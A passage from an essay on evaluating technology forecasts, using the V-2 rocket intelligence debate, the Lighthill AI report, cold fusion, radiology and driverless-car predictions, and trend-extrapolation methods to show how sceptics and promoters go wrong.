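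This whole argument depends on the fuel being solid. According to Weapons and Warfare, everybody in the debate assumed at that stage that it was. But the V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. It carried about nine tons of these propellants, weighed nearly 13 tons in total, and rose vertically under its own power from a small flat platform.

The idea of liquid fuel had been published long before 1943. The American engineer Robert Goddard suggested it in a paper in 1919, launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and described later experiments in another paper in 1936. Hermann Oberth, who worked in Germany, published a technical book on it in 1923. The German army also doubted it at first. In January 1932 the head of its ballistics section reported that black powder was still the only practical propellant "at the moment", but he let the work on liquid fuel continue, and by December 1934 two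 liquid-fuelled rockets had climbed nearly a mile and a half. Cherwell's assumption in 1943 was therefore about a decade out of date.

R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, started from the evidence rather than from a design. His interim report of 26 June 1943 (published by the National Archives as *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*) drew mainly on secret agents, prisoners of war and aerial photographs. Each could mislead, but the Germans would have found it much harder to plant the same false story in all three. Jones concluded that the rocket was real, that the Germans had trouble controlling it in flight, and that their engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least the following year. The only immediate countermeasure he could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

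He was right about all of this but wrong about the weight, which he put at 40 to 80 tons, three to six times the true figure. The assumption of solid fuel may well have caused this mistake too. The objects in the photographs were about 38 feet long and six or seven feet across, and a solid cylinder of cordite that size would weigh roughly 50 to 65 tons.

Three days later, at a meeting in the Cabinet War Room, Cherwell called an 80-ton rocket absurd and said that the Germans had built dummies to frighten the British, according to Weapons and Warfare. His objection to the 80-ton estimate was a good one, but he treated it as proof that there was no rocket, so he had to explain the photographs as a hoax.

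The government sided with Jones and Sandys, and the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde in August. The error in the rocket's estimated weight mattered little to this decision, because the case for bombing depended on whether the rocket existed. It mattered much more to anyone estimating the damage London would suffer.

Even those who believed in the rocket expected the wrong kind. Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, thought that such a heavy weapon would probably need launching sites with railway lines and turntables. The real sites were groups of small platforms set into the surface of a road. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, another chapter of the official history, the people studying the photographs would probably have missed them if they had not known where to look. Cherwell was therefore wrong to count the absence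 of ramps as evidence against the rocket.

The estimates improved only when investigators could examine physical remains. In June 1944 a test rocket came down in Sweden, and two British officers who inspected it found signs that it used liquid oxygen. Polish agents collected fragments of other rockets.

| Date | Estimate by | Whole rocket | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 1943 | Jones | 40–80 tons | – |
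| 29 June 1943 | Cherwell | A hoax | – |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | – | 3–7 tons, judging by craters |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | About 12 tons | About 1 ton |
| Actual weapon | | Nearly 13 tons | Just under 1 ton |

Most of the sceptics had changed their minds well before this. Air Chief Marshal Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in a dispatch published in The Gazette that by early winter 1943 few people in responsible positions still doubted the rocket.

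After their overestimates, the advisers made the opposite mistake. On 6 September 1944, as Allied armies overran northern France and Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff said that London no longer needed to expect rocket attacks. An intelligence officer at Hill's headquarters objected that the rocket could still reach London from the western Netherlands. The next day, Sandys announced the defeat of the V-1 flying bomb and the end of London's agony (Phillips 2024, *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*). The first V-2 hit Chiswick, in west London, on the evening of 8 September and killed three people. The government at first blamed the explosion on a gas main.

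A sceptic could have made a much better case about the rocket's effects. Its warhead was roughly as powerful as the flying bomb's, and the Germans could make flying bombs far more quickly and cheaply. But Cherwell had disputed the capability claim, which the evidence supported.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted somebody from outside the field to assess AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

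Lighthill was perhaps less independent than this suggests. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar argues that the council steered him beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have worried about costs. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text or translating languages. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was "building robots", which for him meant any program or device that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played games or stacked simulated blocks. Its defenders said it formed a bridge between the other two. He thought A and C had made respectable but disappointing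 progress and B had largely failed.

Lighthill argued that the general cause of the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program looks for a plan by trying every possible sequence of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster could manage only three more steps in the same time. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people had built into them a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. Such knowledge reduces the number of choices worth trying. If it leaves only two sensible choices at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps to try.

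Much of this was correct. The general problem-solving programs of 1972 did not work on real problems, and faster computers alone would not have made them work. Lighthill also reported, with evident sympathy, the common view that nobody would build a general system that learned and could handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. He was far more accurate about dates than the scientists who had predicted in letters to him an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, or machines cleverer than people by 2000. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, which was more careful than his reputation suggests.

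He went wrong when he treated the limits of existing methods as limits of the task. He thought learning from examples was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten spoken digits, so he assumed people would have to supply the knowledge by hand. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and thought the prospects for commercially useful machine translation were poor. Computers now do both routinely by learning from enormous numbers of examples. The combinatorial explosion is as real as it was in 1972, but these systems do not try every combination, and nobody writes out their knowledge for them.

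John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of AI's founders, objected to the categories themselves. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he said they left no room for the field's main scientific aim, which was to study how problem solving works, whether a person or a machine does it. He also pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had devoted much of their work to reducing it.

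Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group, in Edinburgh, compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and it would be odd to judge aerodynamics as the business of building wind tunnels. He added that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States was putting at least twenty times as much effort into the field as Britain.

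Both men had an interest in the outcome, and Michie used his reply to ask for an American computer. But McCarthy conceded that the field had been only moderately successful, and he complained that inventors of general methods had published predictions with dates that they then missed. His own forecasts about computer chess were also unreliable. He lost a £250 bet that programs would get well beyond amateur level by 1978. Defenders of a technology, like its critics, can also assume the wrong design. McCarthy expected that master-level play would take more than better versions of existing search methods, yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching very fast.

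The report seems to have damaged British AI. An overview accompanying the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next major initiative came out of a review meeting in September 1982. According to *What is science for?*, people have considered the criticisms a major cause of the slowdown in research. The council already had doubts, so some of the decline might have happened without the report.

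When a funder's adviser dismisses a field in this way, the dismissal can help make itself true. Lighthill predicted in a report to its funders that category B would lose prestige and then money. If the field had then stagnated, it would have been hard to tell whether he had foreseen this or caused it. But most of the research was being done in America, and Britain mainly reduced its own share.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

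Arthur C. Clarke, whose own forecasts were fairly good by Karnofsky's count, described two kinds of failed dismissal in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, the sceptic has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered, and the sceptic doesn't allow for that.

Cherwell's dismissal was mostly a failure of nerve, because the work on liquid fuel had been published and the photographs were available to him. Rutherford's and Lighthill's were mostly failures of imagination, because nobody discovered fission until five years after Rutherford's dismissal, and the learning methods that eventually worked needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1972.

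An adviser can reduce the risk of a failure of nerve by searching the literature and asking people who work on other designs. But no search will find a discovery that nobody has made, so the adviser can only reserve some probability for routes that nobody has thought of, and more of it for a claim about 2050 than for one about 2028.

Rutherford, Cherwell and Lighthill each mistook a sound objection to one approach for an objection to the goal itself. Rutherford knew of no route to atomic power and spoke as if there were none. Cherwell ruled out a design that the Germans were not using. Lighthill treated the failure of existing methods as a lasting limit on what machines could do.

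Suppose there are five independent ways of building something, and each has only a 10% chance of working by a given date. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. A sceptic could therefore be right to doubt each approach and still be wrong to dismiss the claim that the thing will be built by then. If all five depend on solving the same problem, the chance of success may be little better than 10%. Sceptics therefore have a much stronger case when they can point to an obstacle that every approach has to overcome.

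### The dismissals nobody remembers

The obvious objection to all this is that Rutherford, Cherwell and Lighthill are famous precisely because events went against them. If scientists had dismissed a thousand proposals and been right about 950, an author could still fill a book with the other fifty. Readers of the book would come away distrusting experts who were right 95% of the time. To calculate a base rate, somebody would need the whole thousand, including all the perpetual-motion machines that patent offices have turned away, and nobody has such a list. (A regular series of forecasts, such as the official projections of solar power that kept coming out too low, gives a fairer test because researchers can score every one.)

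This objection is right, and it limits how the three stories can be used. An adviser can learn from them how a dismissal goes wrong, but not how often this happens. They also give no reason to believe a claim just because experts reject it. People are strongly tempted to use them this way when arguing with today's AI sceptics. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds that disagreements over whether advanced AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history and technological change than on technical facts, so someone with a stock of embarrassing quotations can do well in these arguments without any evidence about AI.

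Some confident dismissals have also been correct. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than they believed any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, the world had a cheap new source of energy. Within weeks, many physicists said the claim was wrong.

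Some of these physicists argued that no known mechanism could make fusion happen in such conditions. That argument alone would have been no better than Rutherford's. But they also calculated how many neutrons the apparatus should emit if fusion were producing the heat. When two nuclei of heavy hydrogen fuse in the ordinary way, they release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of fusion power produces nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Those neutrons would have given anyone working beside an unshielded cell a dangerous dose within minutes. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and they had reported millions of times fewer neutrons than fusion would have emitted in producing the heat they claimed.

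Their supporters replied that this might be a new kind of fusion that released heat without neutrons, which made attempts to repeat the experiment even more important. Teams at the California Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory built similar cells and found neither the radiation nor convincing extra heat. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy reported that the evidence was not persuasive and opposed a special research programme, though it was open to modest funding for well-designed experiments. A group funded by Google tried again and reported in 2019 that it had also found no sign of cold fusion.

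The critics of cold fusion tested the design its inventors had described, whereas Cherwell tested one he had assumed. The critics also looked for something that should have been there if the claim was true, since a cell that produces useful heat has to produce it in other people's laboratories too. Cherwell learned nothing from not seeing a ramp in the photographs, because the rocket didn't need one.

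The cold-fusion critics were also right to claim only that these cells did not produce fusion at room temperature. It would have been wrong to say in 1989 that such fusion was impossible. Physicists had known since the 1950s that fusion can occur at low temperatures with the help of short-lived particles called muons, although it uses more energy than it yields.

### Questions for a sceptic

Suppose a professor tells the minister that AI systems will not be doing a month of software work by the end of 2028, because they lose track of what they are doing on long tasks. The adviser can ask a few questions to find out whether this is a good argument or a repeat of Lighthill's.

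- What exactly will not happen, and by when? If the professor means that today's systems cannot do a month's work, this may be true in December 2026 and still say little about 2028.
- Which design does the objection apply to? A system that works alone from memory may lose track where one that keeps written notes, or divides the work among several copies, does not. The adviser should ask whether anyone is building the alternatives and whether they would run into the same problem.
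- Is there a reason why the obstacle should last? A law of physics or a mathematical proof is a reason. "Nobody has managed it" is weaker, especially if the systems have been losing track later and later with each new version.
- If the claim were on course, what should be visible by now, and has anybody looked for it? The professor's case is stronger if a careful test should have found progress and found none.
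- How does the professor explain the evidence on the other side? Cherwell had to suppose an elaborate German hoax. Someone who puts every good result down to marketing should be able to account for results from testers with nothing to sell.
- What probability does the professor give the claim, and what result would raise it? "About 5%, and I'd go to 20% if a system finished a week-long project without help" gives the minister something to use. "It's all hype" does not.

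## Why confident promises go wrong

People who promise too much tend to see a system do part of a job, or do the whole job once, and set a date by which it will do the whole job everywhere. This is the reverse of the mistake confident sceptics often make, which is to treat a flaw in one approach as a flaw in the goal. Promises made in the 2010s about radiologists and driverless cars are now old enough to check.

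### One task taken for a whole job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped to develop, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years". People who retell the story usually leave out this hedge, but the longer deadline has also passed without the forecast coming true.

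Hinton made a capability claim and gave advice that depended on an effect claim. Even if deep learning came to read scans better than doctors, stopping the training of radiologists would make sense only if hospitals then needed fewer of them. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a country that took the advice in 2016 would have started to run out of new ones in about 2021.

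Hospitals still needed radiologists. Eight years after the forecast, the physician writing in the New Republic described the largest radiologist shortage in history, with some centres months behind on their scans. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) estimated that Americans had about 93 million CT scans in 2023, roughly 30% more than in 2007.

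Some evidence that people cite against Hinton is about a different job. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Technologists operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images. The shortage fits growing demand for scans, but it is not evidence of whether AI can replace radiologists.

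The profession survived even though many AI products were available for it. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and about three quarters of them, or roughly a thousand, were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). In June 2026 Hinton put the number of approved scan-reading systems at about a hundred.

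Hinton, who now says he was "way early", gave that figure in an interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he also explained why his forecast had failed. Demand for health care is elastic, he said, so when AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, hospitals do more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Other radiologists have further duties, such as discussing treatments with patients.

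An adviser could have found his second mistake in 2016. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) had observed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that work without creating any more, each scan would have needed 36% less of a radiologist's time, and hospitals could have kept every radiologist busy by doing about 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). One study of a few hospitals can't establish how radiologists everywhere spend their time, but it was a good reason to doubt that the profession would disappear. The forecast, which turned out to be wrong, was therefore already hype by the standards of 2016.

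Hinton's point about demand is harder to confirm. CT scanning was growing long before hospitals had much AI, partly because populations were ageing. If AI had made scan reading plentiful and cheap, hospitals would hardly be competing for radiologists at $571,000 a year. More likely, demand grew mainly for other reasons, and AI has not yet saved radiologists enough time to keep up.

Even a system that reads scans better than a doctor may not replace the doctor. Assodigitale reports that Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, imagines a system that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would overlook only 0.5% of nodules (5% of 10%). In practice, they would miss some of the same ones. The radiologist would also have to judge when to overrule the system, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a difficult skill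 because the system is nearly always right.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. He is more confident about call centres, where he thinks demand is not elastic and AI will replace everyone. His interviewer replied that people who build such systems see AI taking the simple calls while staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Before relying on the call-centre forecast, an adviser would want to know whether Hinton knows more about call centres than he did about radiology.

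### Driverless cars

In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. Over the next few years, companies promised that such rides would soon be ordinary.

| Promise | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: Tesla will have complete autonomy | December 2015 | About two years later | Tesla's cars drive unsupervised only in limited zones |
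| Ford: a ride service using cars without steering wheels or pedals | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless venture in 2022 |
| Lyft: most of its rides in self-driving cars | September 2016 | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
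| Waymo: up to a million trips a day | March 2018 | 2022 | About 71,000 a day in late 2026 |
| Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |

These promises are well known because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. Some people in the industry were more careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that people had read estimates of three years and of thirty for the arrival of self-driving cars, and that the truth was "a bit of both". He expected the cars to come first to places with easy roads and good weather. Waymo, which grew out of the project, first opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, in the dry suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

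Public evidence supported Urmson's caution. In January 2016 Google told California's regulator that its test drivers had taken control 341 times in 424,000 miles of testing, either because the car handed it over or for safety. That is about once every 1,200 miles, or roughly once a month for a typical American motorist. All the promises in the table came after that report, except Musk's first one.

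Driverless taxis are now a business in some cities. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo began fully autonomous rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024. The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and now gives more than 500,000 in 15 American markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) cites Waymo's own safety data, in which its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

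The business is still small and expensive. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That loss includes other ventures in the division. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

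Tesla is further behind. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that its service covers parts of six metropolitan areas and had driven nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September. Waymo had driven 271 million by the end of June. Tesla now says that customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only in zones where its taxis already operate. It has told owners whose cars have an older computer that they would need new hardware to do this. Tesla was introducing that computer when Musk promised a million robotaxis. The Texas figure in the table comes from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet.

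Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from freeways, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides nationwide (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars in June because they might drive at speed into lanes closed for roadworks (UA.News, *Waymo suspends robotaxi rides on US highways*).

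So the promoters were wrong about the dates and the scale but right that driverless taxis could be built. Anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2020 that the technology would never work made Lighthill's mistake. Nobody has reached the harder goal of a private car that can take its owner anywhere without supervision.

### Why one good run proves so little

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake, and steered the other 50 miles or so themselves. Waymo's first public driverless service opened 25 years later.

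Much of the delay arises because small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it rises to about 95%. The table below gives the chances for shorter and longer tasks. Its last column represents the month of software work in the example claim, assuming one step every six minutes for 167 hours.

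| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 1,670 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 19% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 85% |

To complete the month's work four times in five, a system could make only about one mistake in every 7,500 steps, an accuracy of roughly 99.987%. A system that made ten times as many mistakes would still look nearly perfect in a ten-step demonstration.

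A promoter can also choose which attempt to show. If a system finishes a task 61% of the time, someone who films five attempts has a 99% chance of recording at least one success. In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car apparently driving itself across Silicon Valley. Tesla engineer Ashok Elluswamy later testified that the route had been mapped in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs, as Reuters reported in 2023. Elluswamy now runs Tesla's AI work and gave the new date of 2027.

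The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at one step doesn't affect success at another. Real tasks break these assumptions, so the actual completion rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one. Suppose a system never fails on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the rest. Its average is still 99% per step, but it finishes 68% of the 50-step tasks instead of the calculated 61%. But a system that does well on isolated steps may do worse in the middle of a long task, where it has to build on its own earlier work.

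Error recovery makes a bigger difference. If a system that gets 99% of steps right also notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and it finishes the 50-step task about 95% of the time. If it repairs half of them, it finishes about 78% of the time. A programmer or an AI system can test a program, undo a bad change and try again. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed has far less chance to recover. The slow progress of driverless cars is therefore a weak guide to how long AI will take to do a month of software work, at least where tests reveal the mistakes.

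Safety on the road is also slow to prove. El Español's figure for human drivers is equivalent to one injury crash every 265,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a more than 99.9% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without injuring anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo's driverless cars have only recently covered about that distance.

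### Why early dates attract money

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, review research showing that expectations about a technology attract investment and persuade other organisations to join in long before anyone knows whether those expectations are correct. Once funders accept a promise, engineers come under pressure to deliver it and rivals to match it. Geels and Smit (2000), in *Failed Technology Futures*, argue that promoters often exaggerate their early promises to attract attention and money.

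After Ford promised driverless cars for 2021, a competitor that said 2030 would have had trouble explaining to investors why it was nine years slower. Missing a date, meanwhile, may do a company very little harm. Tesla failed to deliver the million robotaxis it had promised for 2020, yet it became the world's most valuable carmaker that year.

Waymo has been more cautious, but it also makes promises when it raises money. In February, Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion and was "laying the groundwork" for rides in over 20 additional cities in 2026. It operated in six American metropolitan areas at the time and had reached 15 markets by December. Anyone who took the announcement as a promise to open in 20 more cities will be disappointed, though Waymo promised only groundwork. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports that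 the company also aims to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year, which will be much easier to check.

Early dates would attract the most attention even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose ten companies honestly estimate when a technology will be ready, the true answer is ten years, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest estimate will be about 5.4 years. If investors and journalists listen to the company with the earliest date, they will hear a forecast more than four years too early, although the ten companies are right on average. This may be why technology has a reputation for arriving late, even though Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early.

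Money doesn't explain every bad promise. Hinton was giving a talk, not raising funds. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that people who produce technical knowledge tend to be less certain of it than people who rely on it from a short distance away, because the producers know its weaknesses. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but he saw radiologists' work from a distance.

### Amara's law and the hype cycle

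People who have heard many failed promises often rely on Amara's law, the rule of thumb that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. The rule fits driverless cars quite well so far, and it sounds plausible for almost any technology. But Amara didn't derive it from a measurement, and it doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run is, so if a technology disappoints after ten years, a believer can say that the short run isn't over yet.

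There are also plenty of apparent exceptions. Supersonic passenger travel disappointed people in the long run as well as the short run. Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, which would be a short-run underestimate. People probably find the law convincing because they remember technologies such as the internet, which disappointed investors in 2000 and later changed most industries. Technologies that disappointed investors and then vanished are easier to forget.

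Since 1995, Gartner, a research and consulting company, has published the "hype cycle", a curve showing how expectations of a technology change over time. Expectations rise to a peak after the technology first attracts notice, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more slowly to a plateau as people learn to use the technology productively. Every year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve.

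The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts in 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, of which over 50 had appeared for a single year and never returned. Only a handful had moved along even a reasonable part of the curve. *The Economist* built on his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. These figures are rough, because Gartner can drop a technology from its chart for editorial reasons, but far more technologies would complete the curve if it were a law.

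Academic work also gives the curve little support. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared expectations about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the peaks and declines had quite different shapes. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The Hype Cycle Model*, reviewed the research and found inconsistent results and little theory to explain why technologies should follow the curve.

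Suppose an adviser in 2019 wanted to know when driverless taxis would carry half a million passengers a week. Expectations were falling, so the hype cycle suggested that the technology was in the trough before a recovery. But expectations also fall when a technology is about to be abandoned, and the curve looks the same in both cases until afterwards. Even an adviser who knew that a recovery was coming could not have used the curve to choose between 2021 and 2040, because it has no fixed timescale. Amara's law would have been no better. Waymo's count of miles between interventions would have been much more useful, because the adviser could have compared it with the rate a service needed.

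### Questioning a promoter

Suppose a company that sells AI coding systems tells the minister that the example claim is certain to come true, and shows a recording of its system completing a month-long project. The adviser should first ask who chose the project, how many times the system attempted it, and how much help the system had. Results from the next twenty projects a customer chooses, including every failure, would be far better evidence than the recording.

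The adviser can then ask what happens when the system makes a mistake, and whether the system detects it or somebody else has to. If the company reports 99% success per step, the adviser can ask how many steps a real project has. A promoter who has run a dependable service will know its common failures and their consequences, while one who has only given demonstrations may not.

To support its claim about jobs, the company should be able to say what programmers do all week and which of those tasks the system does. Asking some programmers the same question would also help, since Hinton's mistake came from relying on one unusual radiologist. The effect on jobs also depends on how much more software customers will buy if the system makes it cheaper. Suppose each programmer becomes twice as productive. The number of jobs then falls by a fifth if customers buy 60% more software, and stays the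 same if they buy twice as much.

The adviser should collect the company's earlier promises, with their original wording and dates, and ask whether it has been late before and, if so, what it changed in its forecasting method. The adviser should also ask what the company needs the minister to believe, and whether it is currently raising money or seeking a contract.

Finally, what progress should be visible by the end of June 2027 if the claim is on track? Would the company accept a contract that pays only if the system works as claimed by the promised date?

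## Extending a measured trend

An adviser who distrusts both the sceptic and the promoter can measure past progress and extend the trend. In the studies of past forecasts, this method generally predicted dates more accurately than expert opinion did, and it needs only a record of past values and a little arithmetic. However, people who use it often leave out the margin of error, which grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead.

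### Exponential trends and Wright's law

A quantity changes exponentially if it rises or falls by the same percentage every year. If a product costs C₀ today and its cost falls at a constant rate r, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−rt)

With r at 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves every seven years or so. For something that grows, it is easier to use the doubling time T, the time the quantity takes to double:

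Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. An exponential trend is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, so anyone can extend it with a ruler.

Wright's law replaces time with experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. If the first unit costs C₁ and x is cumulative output, then

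C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). When b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in output, cut it by 89%.

If costs fall simply because time passes, a government can wait for a technology to become cheap. If they fall because factories gain experience, as Wright's law holds, subsidies for early buyers will make it cheap sooner. Past data rarely settle which explanation is right, because when output grows by a steady percentage each year, both predict the same steady percentage fall in costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both on historical costs and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two sets of forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Cheaper products also sell more, so low costs may be a cause of high output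 as well as a result of it.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such a trend can be trusted. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model the effect of a shock lasts. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight line through the whole record assumes instead that the price will soon return to the line.

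To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from today's cost. New shocks will push the cost off course, and if each has variance σ², their total variance after τ years is σ²τ. The average itself is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecaster repeats the same mistake for every year of the forecast, it adds σ²τ²/m. Together these give

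Error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from ten past changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. Its square root is about 2.7, so the typical error is about 2.7 times the noise in a single year. The error rises to about 3.1 times that noise because the forecaster must also estimate σ from the same ten changes. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 60, and 40 of that comes from the error in the estimated drift. Waiting for a longer record therefore improves distant forecasts much more than near ones.

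Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, looking up to 20 years ahead and using five yearly changes for each forecast. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because shocks tend to persist, so a good year is more likely to follow another good year. Allowing for this raises the typical error in the five-year example to about four times the yearly noise.

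Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to expect progress too early or too late. The fastest-improving technologies also improved most erratically, which is a reason to put wide margins of error on AI forecasts.

### Solar and nuclear power

In 1956 a solar module cost $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 the price was $0.82 per watt. Since 1980 it had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. Extending that trend with Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030. The 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.18, and there is a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013. Even with this wide range, a government in 2013 could have concluded that solar power would very probably become much cheaper.

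By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about ten cents a watt. The model's central forecast for that year was 27 cents, so prices fell faster than the central forecast but stayed inside its 95% range.

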